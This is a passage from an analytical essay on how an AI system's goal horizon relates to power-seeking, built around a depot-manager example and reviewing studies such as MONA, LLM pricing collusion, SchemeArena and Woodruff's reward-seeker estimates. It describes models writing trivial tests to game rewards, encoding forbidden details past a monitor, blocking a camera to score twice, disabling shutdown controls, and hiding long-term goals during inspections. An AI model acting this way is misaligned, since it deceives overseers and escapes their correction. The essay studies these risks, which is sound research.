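Critics of the essay also questioned the comparison with weather. Weather varies around a long-run average, but wealth and technology have kept growing over long periods. An early lead in either can last or even grow, so its effects are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day ten years from now.

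The argument is more convincing as a claim about who would win a contest for control. Barak and Edelman compare AI systems that have long-term goals with people who have powerful short-term AI tools, rather than with unaided people. Such tools could help defenders, for example by letting them prove that far more software is secure. An honest predictor would account for these defenses and forecast a poor result for an attempt to seize the sorting hubs. The rule might then select actions that gain kinds of power people defend less carefully, such as long contracts or customers who cannot easily switch to another company.

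Breaking into a computer network this week is also a short-term task, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking. A distant target can give a system reason to carry out many such tasks. The system's success may then depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools, and much less on how well anyone can predict events ten years ahead.

Barak and Edelman prefer to use AI as an adviser that explains how each decision would improve something people can measure, then leaves the choice to them. They contrast this with an AI chief executive whose strategy people would have to follow blindly for years. A selection rule with a ten-year target is closer to the chief executive, because it selects actions using only the forecast. The manager could require an explanation for every candidate, which would remove the most baffling plans. But a plan to buy the only other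 depot in the district, so that customers have nowhere else to go, could still pass, because it is easy to explain and its effect on parcel numbers is easy to measure.

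## What experiments show when only the horizon is changed

The worked examples so far predict that a system with too short a horizon cannot do its job, one with a longer horizon does the job as intended, and one with a still longer horizon gains more by getting around its overseers. Testing this requires changing only the horizon, which few researchers have done. In the most thorough attempt, from January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared systems trained with MONA, which optimizes one step at a time and adds an approval score, to systems trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same feedback.

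### The two objectives and the theorem

At step i, an ordinary reinforcement learner learns to pick the action aᵢ that maximizes its reward now plus the rewards it expects later:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

MONA keeps only the current step:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. In the settings with language models, both methods received the same scores after each step. The only difference was that ordinary training also used the second step's score to adjust what the model did in the first.

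Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram with arrows from causes to effects to prove that a MONA system has no incentive to influence later scores. A system has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a score it maximizes. An ordinary learner maximizes all its later rewards, so such paths run through the current state sᵢ and every state after it. A MONA system maximizes only the scores rᴵ and rᴬ for step i, so it has an incentive to control sᵢ and those two scores, but not any later state or reward.

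A MONA system's actions still change later states, and it may still cheat by chance or out of habit. The theorem also does not cover population-based training, where developers copy whichever of several systems has done best over time.

Long-run results also do not always improve steadily as the horizon lengthens. In a small decision problem constructed by Farquhar and colleagues, a system that looks one step ahead takes a path worth 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path with a better two-step total but an overall value of −91. Because a short-sighted system can happen to find a good long-run strategy, they could not prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of cheating. They support MONA with an argument about incentives and three experiments.

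| Setting | System | Runs per method | How a system can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | Write tests so easy that bad code passes |
| Summarize a loan application, then decide | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | Pass on a detail that the decision must ignore |
| Push a box into a hole | Exact calculation, and a small neural network | 10 for the network | Block a camera and score twice |

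### Writing tests and judging loans

In the first setting, Gemini read a programming problem, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote code to pass its own tests. A frozen copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests covered the problem. The code earned up to one point for passing, minus 0.002 points per character. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

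Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that its code could easily pass. After about 500 training steps, it often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then submitted a function that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting also shortened the code by eight characters, which gained it 0.016 points. The model's measured reward ended up higher than under MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

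Under MONA, the model had no incentive either to write easy tests or to avoid them. Ten copies of a correct test get the maximum score for correctness, so in the first step they score at least as well as a varied set. The model probably kept writing varied tests because Gemini already tended to. A bare selection rule has no such tendency, so it could easily choose the ten copies when the scores tie.

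The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. For example, in the second step, the model could write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately.

In the loan setting, the model first summarized an application, leaving out a personal detail it was not allowed to use. It then had to accept or reject the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that using the forbidden detail raised the score, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey the detail through the tone of the summary, which the monitor did not catch, and its score rose above the highest level possible without the detail. Under MONA, the score stayed at about that level. When the researchers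 changed only the forbidden detail in an application, the ordinary system's decisions changed and the MONA system's did not.

Both settings have only two steps, so they compare a one-step horizon with a two-step one. They still show that extending the horizon to the second step can be enough to make a system misuse the first.

### From failure to cheating in the gridworld

The third setting allows many more horizons. An agent moves around a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in, so an agent that leaves the camera's view clear can score only once. But if the agent first blocks the view with one box, it can push the other into the hole undetected and then push in the first one too.

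In the main version, Farquhar and colleagues calculate exactly which move leads to the highest total over the next M moves, for different values of M. The agent takes that move and does not learn from experience. Of the three settings, the gridworld therefore works most like forecast maximization, with an exact calculation in place of the predictor.

A simplified example that leaves out approval shows why the horizon matters. Suppose pushing one box straight in takes 5 moves, while the cheat gets the first box in at move 10 and the second at move 15.

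| Moves the agent looks ahead | Push one box straight in | Block the camera first | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.04 | −0.04 | Fails, because no plan pays in time |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Pushes in one box |
| 15 | 0.95 | 1.85 | Cheats |

With a horizon of 14 moves or fewer, blocking the camera only delays the first point. A 15-move horizon includes the second point, which makes the delay worthwhile. The same crossover occurs for the worker who spends ten idle days getting better equipment.

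The study's results followed this sequence of failure, intended behavior and cheating as the horizon grew. The changes were gradual across starting positions because the boxes start closer to the hole or the camera in some positions than in others.

Approval lets the agent succeed with a shorter horizon. The researchers based approval on how well a policy that pushes in only one box would do from each position. In the simplified example, a position five moves from success is worth 0.95 and one four moves away is worth 0.96. An agent that looks only one move ahead can therefore gain 0.01 by moving in the right direction. Blocking the camera takes the agent further from the intended solution, so its approval falls.

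Errors in the approval can easily hide such small differences. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. In the noisiest version, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, many times the difference between one move and the next in the example. Even with large errors, some horizons produced good performance without cheating. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided cheating better than it did with very noisy approval.

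The safe range of horizons also depended on how hard cheating was. On larger boards, both the honest solution and the cheat took longer, so the range moved to longer horizons. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and with each extra box, cheating appeared only at a longer horizon. Without good approval, the safe range runs roughly from the time the task takes to the time the cheat takes. If a system can cheat faster than it can do the task, there may be no safe range. Developers will rarely know how long the quickest cheat takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise estimating it cautiously.

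Blocking the camera is the closest thing in the study to power-seeking. The camera can end the episode, so blocking it prevents a stop. The agent would push one box straight in if blocking the camera didn't disable it, so its choice counts as power-seeking in the sense used here. It is a very limited kind, because the agent gains nothing it could use for another purpose, nobody tries to unblock the camera, and the advantage ends with the episode. Writing easy tests is even further from gaining power, because it raises a score without giving the system more resources, access or protection.

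### What trained systems learn

The researchers also trained a small neural network in the gridworld, ten times with each method. Ordinary training led to cheating, and MONA led to the intended behavior. They then used MONA to train a network that already cheated every time, and the network unlearned the cheat. This suggests that MONA does more than keep a network from discovering the cheat.

However, a longer horizon does not always produce the strategy it rewards. In an experiment Farquhar and colleagues report in an appendix, two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent could afford to outbid the other in exactly half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training over the whole series to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of signaling to each other and earned higher rewards when they experimented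 with cooperation, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect the cause was the training setup, which had longer episodes and two agents learning at once.

The trained auction agents had to discover a strategy by trial and error and then repeat it often enough to learn it, whereas a selection rule only needs the strategy to appear on its list once, with an accurate forecast. The agents' failure to learn collusion is therefore weak evidence that a selection rule with the same horizon would avoid it.

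### When approval comes from outcomes

In these experiments, approval did not depend on what happened after each action. Farquhar and colleagues changed this in a follow-up to the loan experiment. They had a frozen model, one that no longer learns, decide on the loan after reading each summary, and they used the score of its decision as the approval for that summary. The system in training still optimized only one step and gained nothing from its own later decisions, but it again learned to pass on the forbidden detail, because the tone of the summary influenced the frozen model.

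This is nearly forecast maximization. Let a be a summary and Y the score of the decision that follows. The conditional forecast is

F(a) = E[Y | do(a)], assuming that the frozen model decides

Each trial with the frozen model gives one sample of Y. Over many trials, the average approval for a summary approaches F(a), the number an honest predictor would give without any trials. Replacing the trials with such a predictor would therefore reward the same summaries, with less random variation.

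Farquhar and colleagues expect a prediction market to have the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden detail in a summary and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that anything was wrong.

The continuation assumption still limits which cheats are rewarded. When the researchers examined ordinary training, they found that the model's early summaries also worked on a frozen decision-maker. Later, the model developed signals that its own second step could read better but the frozen decision-maker could read less well. A forecast that assumes a frozen decision-maker gives these later signals less credit but fully rewards the early summaries.

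At the other extreme, a forecast can assume the best possible behavior from then on. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of the best policy for the measured reward, MONA's choices are also optimal for that reward, as in the one-step equivalence with Q*. In the gridworld, the best policy for the measured reward blocks the camera.

The experiment with outcome-based approval covers one setting with two steps, so it cannot show how often the problem would arise elsewhere.

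### The 2026 reproduction

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Heath reproduced part of the gridworld study and tried replacing its near-perfect approval with a learned overseer made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behavior, and the other the probability that it would lead to cheating. The approval score was the first estimate minus the second.

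| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About a million | About a million | 1,536 |

Heath reran the exact gridworld calculation but took the percentages in the first two columns from results that the original team had released. These percentages confirm what the original runs found, but they don't add independent evidence about how the neural network would behave in new runs.

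The zero for the learned overseer is hard to interpret. The system trained for roughly one six-hundredth as long as the original systems and usually failed to finish the task, so it may not have learned enough to cheat. Most configurations also had only one run. Heath raises both problems and notes that longer training could lead to either better performance or renewed cheating.

A more basic problem with using this result as evidence about unnoticed cheats is that someone first has to identify which examples are cheating to train the second classifier. The learned overseer's approval is itself a forecast, but its target includes a penalty for the cheating that person identified. A depot manager could similarly subtract the probability of an illegal merger from the forecast of parcel deliveries, but only after thinking of illegal mergers.

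### Language models told to look further ahead

The effect of the horizon is easier to test with language-model agents, because researchers can change the horizon by changing a sentence in the instructions. The closest published test is in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), where agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing products over many rounds. Some agents had instructions to maximize profit over a long period, and others had instructions to maximize only their immediate profit.

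| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One short-sighted and one patient | 10% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The agents had no instructions to collude. Economists explain such results with a simple calculation. Suppose each seller earns 10 per round while both keep prices high. A seller who undercuts the other earns 14 that round, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn 7 from then on. Keeping prices high pays if

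10/(1 − γ) > 14 + 7γ/(1 − γ)

which holds when γ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A short-sighted seller undercuts, while a patient one gives up the quick profit to protect a more valuable arrangement. Keppo and colleagues found that outcomes changed steadily in one direction as they varied the discount factor in the instructions.

This is good evidence that a longer stated horizon can make a language model accept a loss now for an advantage later. High prices also reflect market power, the ability to charge more than competition would normally allow. But the experiment gave the agents no way to seize resources or avoid oversight. The result with five sellers also shows that a long horizon is not enough when other agents can easily undo the advantage.

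*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), a smaller study, found a similar contrast in games where agents divide a resource or choose how much to produce. Agents based on Gemini Pro settled on the usual competitive outcome when told to consider only the current round. When given a goal covering many rounds, the agents changed their choices slowly and cautiously, and they cooperated if the instructions also explained how cooperation could benefit everyone. When the instructions gave no horizon, the agents drifted between short-sighted and long-term play, which suggests that leaving out the horizon does not reliably make agents short-sighted.

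Stating a date does not always make a model act on it either. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline by which the money had to be useful. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, and the leading models chose it in 95 to 100 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, the small model the paper studied most closely, chose the larger sum in about half of these cases, mostly because of the order of the options. An agent like that could behave the same way under near and distant goals simply because it ignores the difference. Forecast maximization avoids this failure if the predictor is accurate.

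In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) told agents to maximize a simulated software company's cash at the end of 500 days, and then tried a 50-day version. They compared only the cash balances at the two lengths, and did not measure whether agents with the longer goal sought more control. Three of the 16 models finished their best 500-day run with more than the starting $1 million, while none of the models in the 50-day version did. Most of the agents struggled to run the business at all, so even a lack of power-seeking would have been hard to interpret.

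Studies that look for power-seeking have not changed only the horizon. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) added a long-term goal to scenarios in which an agent had an ordinary short task. Rates of covert misbehavior rose from 22–32 percent, depending on the model, to 74–81 percent. But the added goals were things like self-preservation and influence, so the agents received a direct instruction to pursue power as well as a longer horizon. The study also kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already misbehaved, which probably raised all the rates.

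*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used a more realistic setting, giving ten models short office tasks in which a forbidden shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or taking another team's credits, would help. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Blocking the honest route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The eight conditions varied monitoring, permission and several other factors, but not the horizon of the goal. The results fit the view that a near target can still reward gaining power that is useful before the deadline, but they cannot show what effect a more distant target would have.

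No published experiment appears to change only the horizon of a language-model agent's goal and then measure whether it seeks resources or avoids oversight. Such a test would be fairly simple for forecast maximization. Researchers could list candidate actions for a simulated company and use the same predictor to forecast the company's expected output under each action after a day, a month, a year and ten years. They could then check whether the top-ranked action gains more power at longer horizons. A second set of forecasts, which assumed that the extra power had no effect on output, would identify the actions chosen because of that power. Running the simulation forward would show whether the long-range forecasts were accurate enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

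## Whether a short horizon stays short when the choice is repeated

Most experiments on time horizons stop after one task, but a depot manager could use the same selection rule every evening for years. Even if each evening's target is only a day away, hundreds of these choices might together amount to a long-range plan. This can happen when gains carry over from one choice to the next, when the predictor learns how the rule will choose later, or when someone keeps the rules that do best in the long run. Otherwise, the choices mostly remain short-sighted when repeated.

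### A window that moves forward each day

Suppose the target each evening is the depot's deliveries over the next five days. A new sorter would reduce deliveries by 200 parcels on the first day, while engineers install it, and add 500 a day from the tenth day, once the staff have learned to use it. Only the loss falls within the five days, so the rule rejects the sorter. The next evening, the window has moved forward by a day, but a sorter bought then would also start to help a day later, so the rule rejects it again. This can happen every evening for a year, although buying the sorter on the first evening would have added nearly 178,000 parcels by the end of that year. A better predictor would not change this, because the forecast of a 200-parcel loss is already correct.

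However, a system with a moving five-day window can finish a project that it would never start. Suppose an extension to the building takes ten days of work, loses 100 parcels on each of those days, and then adds 500 parcels a day. At the start, the next five days bring only losses, so the system doesn't begin. But if a contractor or another AI system has already done the first six days of work, finishing loses 400 parcels over four days and adds 500 on the fifth, so the system completes the extension. A system with longer-term aims could take advantage of this by preparing projects until the remaining steps produce a net gain within the window.

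### When the target is itself a resource

Now suppose the target is the money in the depot's account tomorrow night, and that some trade is always available that increases the balance by 2 percent in a day. A rule that looks one day ahead makes that trade every day. After a year, the balance has grown by a factor of

1.02³⁶⁵ ≈ 1,377

Each trade is worth making for tomorrow's balance alone, and the next evening starts from the larger sum, so the balance compounds over the year without any plan for the year. No real depot could earn 2 percent a day for that long, but slower compounding can happen with any target that helps to produce more of itself, such as computing capacity, subscribers or market share. Delivered parcels do not compound, because a parcel delivered today does not help deliver another tomorrow.

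The earlier test for power-seeking recomputes the forecasts as if extra power made no difference to the target. That test doesn't work here because the target is a form of power. The manager still ends the year with far more control over resources.

The one-day horizon does rule out some ways of growing the money. Suppose the manager could move it into an account that loses 1 percent on the first day and then grows by 3 percent a day. A manager following the rule never moves the money, because doing so would lower the next day's balance, even though moving it on the first day would multiply the balance by about 46,600 over the year. Repeated short-horizon choices build up resources only if each step is worth taking for its immediate gain and the gains carry over.

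Head office can limit the carry-over by taking money out of the account each night:

| What head office removes each night | Balance after a year, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,377 times |
| 1 percent of the balance | 35 times |
| The whole of the day's gain | Unchanged |

Growth can also make protection worth buying. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each day that a regulator seizes the account, and that the manager could end this risk by spending a sum equal to the starting balance. On the first evening, that would empty the account. Once the balance is more than 1,000 times its starting size, the expected loss by tomorrow exceeds the cost of protection, so the manager, still following the one-day rule, buys it. If the account survives that long, it reaches this size after 349 days.

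### A predictor that learns how the rule will choose

With a fixed deadline, every choice made before it has the same target. Suppose three days remain, and the target is total output by the end of the third day. Ordinary work yields 1 unit a day. Building a machine takes the whole first day and yields nothing, but running it yields 5 units a day after that.

The forecast for building depends on which actions are assumed to follow. A predictor trained only on ordinary work may predict that more ordinary work will follow and that nobody will run the machine. Building then scores 2, and working scores 3. But if there were a machine on the second day, the selection rule would choose running it, because that increases output immediately. Once the predictor has learned this, building scores 10.

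| What the predictor expects on later days | Work today | Build today |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 3 | 2 |
| The rule runs a machine if there is one | 3 | 10 |
| The rule also builds a machine if there is time to use it | 6 | 10 |

The target, the deadline and the selection rule are the same in every row. The rule starts to select investment because the predictor now predicts the rule more accurately.

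This is an example of policy iteration, a standard method for solving decision problems. It starts with any policy and forecasts the result of taking each action once and then following that policy. It then switches to the action with the best forecast in every state, and repeats the process with the new policy. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives the guarantee behind the method, the policy improvement theorem. Let v_π(s) be the expected total from state s under policy π, and let q_π(s, a) be the expected total from taking action a first and following π afterward. For a new policy π′, the theorem states:

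If q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s) in every state s, then v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every state s.

If switching to the new policy for one step never lowers the expected total, then switching permanently never lowers it either. The conditional forecast F(a) equals q_π(s, a) when the continuation assumption is π. So each time the predictor is updated to match the rule's behavior and the rule is applied again, the manager completes a round of policy iteration, perhaps unintentionally. When a further round does not improve the policy, the policy is optimal for the target and the forecasts equal Q*.

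Each round can extend the planning by another step. Suppose the machine also needs parts, which take an extra idle day to collect. In the first round, the rule starts running any available machine. In the second, it starts assembling machines from parts, because the forecast now includes running them. In the third, it starts collecting parts. With n steps left before the deadline, n rounds are always enough to reach the best plan.

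The planning never goes past the deadline, though. None of the forecasts include output on the fourth day, so the rule will never learn to build a machine that can't run until then.

A rule with a ten-year target might look harmless in early tests because its predictor doesn't yet forecast that anyone will follow through on an investment. After the predictor has trained on records of the rule's choices, the same rule could seek much more power. A very capable predictor might not need the records, since it could work out the later choices from the rule's code.

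The manager can prevent this by writing the continuation assumption into the question, for example by asking what would happen if an ordinary manager made every later decision. The rule then improves on that manager for only one round, and in the three-day example it never builds the machine. By the theorem, it still does at least as well on the target as the ordinary manager would. But the forecasts describe a future that won't happen, so they are hard to check against results.

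With a moving window, one day's choice can also conflict with the next if the predictor takes the rule into account. On Monday evening, a five-day target covers Tuesday to Saturday. Suppose that servicing the vans on Saturday would reduce deliveries by 100 parcels that day and increase them by 400 on Sunday. Sunday first falls within the target on Tuesday evening, so Monday's forecast assumes that the rule will book the service then. Signing a contract on Monday that commits every van to run on Saturday would therefore raise Monday's forecast by 100 parcels. The gain is small, but it shows that maximizing a five-day forecast can favor restricting later decisions, including those of a human manager.

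### Selection over a population of short-sighted learners

An outer process that selects among learners can also favor long-run investment, even if each learner responds only to immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They had in mind systems such as a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience until the clicks are easier to predict. They hoped that a myopic learner would not try to change its audience, since doing so raises the score only later.

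In one of their "unit tests", a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Reward now | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the reward on the next step by 1. Always cooperating yields 0 per step, while always defecting yields −0.5. A learner with a discount factor of zero should still defect every time, and it passes the test if it does, because defecting shows that its horizon has stayed short.

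Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, even though each one's own updates still ignored future reward.

This happened even when the copying took place after every step and used only the latest reward. A learner that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and −0.5 on each later step, while one that keeps cooperating earns 0. After the first step, then, the defector earns less than the cooperator. The current reward partly reflects earlier choices, so selecting on it can favor learners that gave up immediate reward earlier. When the researchers replaced the copying with an outer process that maximized the total reward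 over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than one.

Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning without any outer process, using a version that kept an average of the past rewards for each action. Ten of 30 runs settled into cooperating most of the time, although only because the researchers had chosen a starting point that favored cooperation. A learner that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, when rewards are higher, and defects after defecting, when they are lower. The average for cooperation therefore includes a gain that came from the previous move. An honest forecast of E[Y | do(a)] avoids this mistake by holding the previous move fixed, which makes defecting better by 0.5 whichever move came before.

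The other unit test used prediction and is closer to training a forecaster. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if its second prediction was above 0.5, the first number would be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier. Ordinary learners passed this test too, while large populations often failed it.

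The proposed remedy, called context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the learner that cooperated gains no advantage in selection. In most cases this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, but with ten learners and copying after every step, up to 20 percent of moves were still cooperative. All the Q-learning runs passed the test with swapping.

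Context swapping did not work well in a more complicated test with a simulated news service. Showing users an article made them more interested in similar ones and affected how often that type of user returned. Population-based training raised the recommenders' accuracy faster, but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. This extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above about 60 percent, which suggests that weaker systems may pass a test like this only because they can't find the opportunity to influence users.

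These experiments show that an outer process can undo a short horizon, but not how often this happens in practice. The learners were tiny, and the researchers built each environment so that investing would be worthwhile.

### What counts as one episode

Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, draws a more general lesson from these results. Developers often call a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation, an episode, but training may actually push a system to get results over a longer period. In one of his examples, a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, and the developers keep the one that does best in the last game. This selection favors agents that can give up reward in early games to do better in the last one, even if their ordinary training treats each game separately.

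Researchers sometimes extend this period on purpose. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, a 2024 paper on agents that train against other learners, uses a procedure that ignores the signals marking the end of each inner episode. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes agents that keep their memory across a block of repeated tasks, so what they learn in one task helps in the next. A user who treats each task as separate would underestimate the horizon of both kinds of agent.

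*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) describes coding agents that trained themselves under selection by their environment. As the agents improved, they solved fewer problems on the first try, and their first-try success rate eventually reached zero in two lineages, while less of their code failed to run. The paper attributes this to the agents learning to write code that would fail in informative ways and then using the feedback to fix it. This resembles cooperating in the unit test, since the agents accept a worse result now for a better one later. But the environment did not penalize debugging, which could explain much of the change even without selection over a long period.

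### Choosing targets by their long-run results

Head office could create a similar pressure without training anything. Suppose it gives some depots the target "parcels delivered tomorrow" and others "customers on long contracts by tomorrow night". The first group delivers 4,000 parcels a day. The second delivers 3,810 on the first day, because its staff spend time on sales, but its daily deliveries then rise by 10 each day as more customers sign long contracts. After a trial period, head office keeps whichever target led to more deliveries.

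| Length of trial | Total with the parcel target | Total with the contract target |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120,000 | 118,650 |
| 365 days | 1.46 million | 2.05 million |

The contract target gives better results in any trial longer than 39 days. Each depot's selection rule covers only one day, but head office has chosen, for its results over a year, a target that builds market power. It might do so without anyone noticing why the target worked so well. Consequence invariance, LawZero's condition on how developers train the predictor, doesn't cover a user's choice of target.

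Carlsmith considers a version of this in which researchers try many training methods and keep the ones that work best. He expects this selection to be so much weaker than ordinary training that it can be ignored when estimating the chance that an AI will scheme. Picking the best of 100 options once a year provides at most about 6.6 bits of information each time, much less than a system can learn from thousands of training updates.

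That comparison is less reassuring for forecast maximization, because the selection rule doesn't need training to pursue a new target. Once head office picks one, the rule will maximize it as far as the candidate actions allow. A little selection among targets is enough to produce power-seeking if one of the options is a near-term target that is easier to meet with more control.

Developers can also connect near targets to a distant result deliberately. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests chaining together short-term forecasts of a long-term outcome, as a way to get useful work from systems that respond only to results they will see soon. For the depot, tonight's target would be tomorrow's forecast of the ten-year total, tomorrow's target would be the next day's forecast of it, and so on. If the forecasts are honest,

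E[tomorrow's forecast of Y | do(a)] = E[Y | do(a)]

so the rule ranks tonight's actions exactly as it would with a ten-year target. The chain contains about 3,650 targets, each of which resolves within a day. Redwood Research warns that incentives of this kind could make a system easier for outsiders to manipulate and make any gaming of the measurements more harmful, and advises developers not to rely mainly on them.

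### Motives that extend past one episode

Unlike a selection rule, a system trained with rewards may learn a goal with a different horizon from the one used in training. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026), an analysis for Redwood Research, Anders Woodruff considers AI systems that want reward for its own sake. Some might care only about reward in the current episode, while others might also care about reward in later episodes, perhaps for every copy of the same model. The broader goal could arise because text about AI usually refers to a model by a single name and developers often train a model to have one consistent identity.

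Training can discourage this goal if episodes affect each other. Suppose an AI cheats on a task and can then earn a second reward for admitting it. A system that cares only about the current reward would confess. One that cares about future tasks might keep quiet so that developers don't fix the loophole, in which case it would lose the second reward. The same applies when several copies work on a shared codebase and each is rewarded for its own part, since a copy that helps the others may lower its own score.

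If training episodes are completely separate, a system can't gain reward in later episodes through its actions, but training also has little chance to penalize a goal that extends beyond the current episode. Such a goal may then persist unnoticed until the system is in a setting where one task affects the next. Resets in training are therefore weaker evidence of a short horizon than resets during use.

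Developers' own testing could also favor the broader goal. A system that cares about later episodes has a reason to behave well during inspections, because failing one could end its chances of future reward. Redwood Research describes a similar process in which developers remove systems that openly grab reward, and some of those left seek continued influence. Such a system might at first care only about getting through the next round of selection. Once it is safely in use, a small concern for longer-term influence could affect its behavior more.

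Woodruff's tentative personal estimates assume that a near-future system is one of three kinds of reward-seeker. He gives a 55 percent chance that it cares only about the current episode, 25 percent that it cares about later episodes and hides this to protect the goal from training, and 20 percent that it cares about later episodes but doesn't protect the goal. Together, the last two give a 45 percent chance that its horizon is longer than the episode.

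A system's goals could also change after training. Redwood Research worries that one copy with a long-term goal could spread it to others through memory files or shared context. A copy that pursues only its current reward has much less reason to pass on its goal, so the long-term goal could prevail even if it arose only once. If developers keep training the system while it is in use and reward each action for its estimated contribution to the whole deployment, the system might come to treat the deployment as one episode.

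In forecast maximization, if an AI agent with a memory proposes the candidate actions, it could develop longer-term goals. It could then fill the list with actions that score well on the forecast for tomorrow and also help it later, and the selection rule would not filter them out.

### Keeping the horizon bounded

In a simulation, developers can restore everything to its original state after each choice. If they also erase the system's memory and never use later results to decide what to keep, an investment made in one choice can't be rewarded in a later one. A real depot doesn't reset, because its vans, contracts and customers are still there the next morning.

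The manager can limit the carry-over most relevant to the target, for example by sending surplus cash to head office, letting contracts expire and starting each evening with a fresh copy of whatever proposes the actions. Less frequent resets can still help. In the 2-percent example, withdrawing the gains every thirty days would cap the balance at about 1.8 times its starting level. Running a system as a series of short deployments helps in a similar way only if the operators clear what it has built up before each renewal and don't base the renewal on long-run gains.

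Avoiding selection on later results is harder, because head office needs those results to tell whether a target is doing harm. It could use them only to reject harmful targets, and judge the rest by same-day performance. This would remove the direct advantage of targets that build market power over a year, but it would still favor targets whose harm appears after the review. Waiting longer before the review would reveal more of the harm, but if head office also counted the gains from that longer period, it would again be selecting for distant results.

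## What a near target leaves out: side effects and influence on people

A near deadline removes the reason to avoid lasting harm along with most of the reason to gain lasting power. Suppose the depot's manager can get rid of old solvent tonight by pouring it down a drain instead of sending a van to a disposal site. That frees the van and adds 40 parcels to tomorrow's deliveries, but the solvent will reach the town's wells in about eight years. If the target is tomorrow's deliveries, the selection rule picks the drain, even if the predictor can forecast exactly how many people will fall ill.

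People who give AI systems short tasks seldom want the systems to ignore later effects. Carlsmith points out that when AI companies train models on brief conversations to be harmless, they mean to prevent all kinds of harm, including harm far in the future. A model should refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years. People also wouldn't accept help with a short task if that help poisoned the drinking water a century later.

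To rule out such plans, the manager has to forecast later harm and let that forecast affect the choice. The score then depends on the distant future again, and a careless way of counting harm can bring back the reasons to gain power that the deadline removed.

### Three plans and two ways of counting damage

Suppose the manager subtracts 0.1 points for each unit of damage that the predictor forecasts over the next century. Other people will cause 20 units unless someone stops them. Plan A scores 10 on the near target and causes another 50 units. Plan B scores 9 and causes no damage. Plan C scores 8 and prevents the other people's 20 units, perhaps by getting a rival depot closed.

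| Plan | Near target | Total damage | Score if all damage counts | Score if only added damage counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 70 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 20 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

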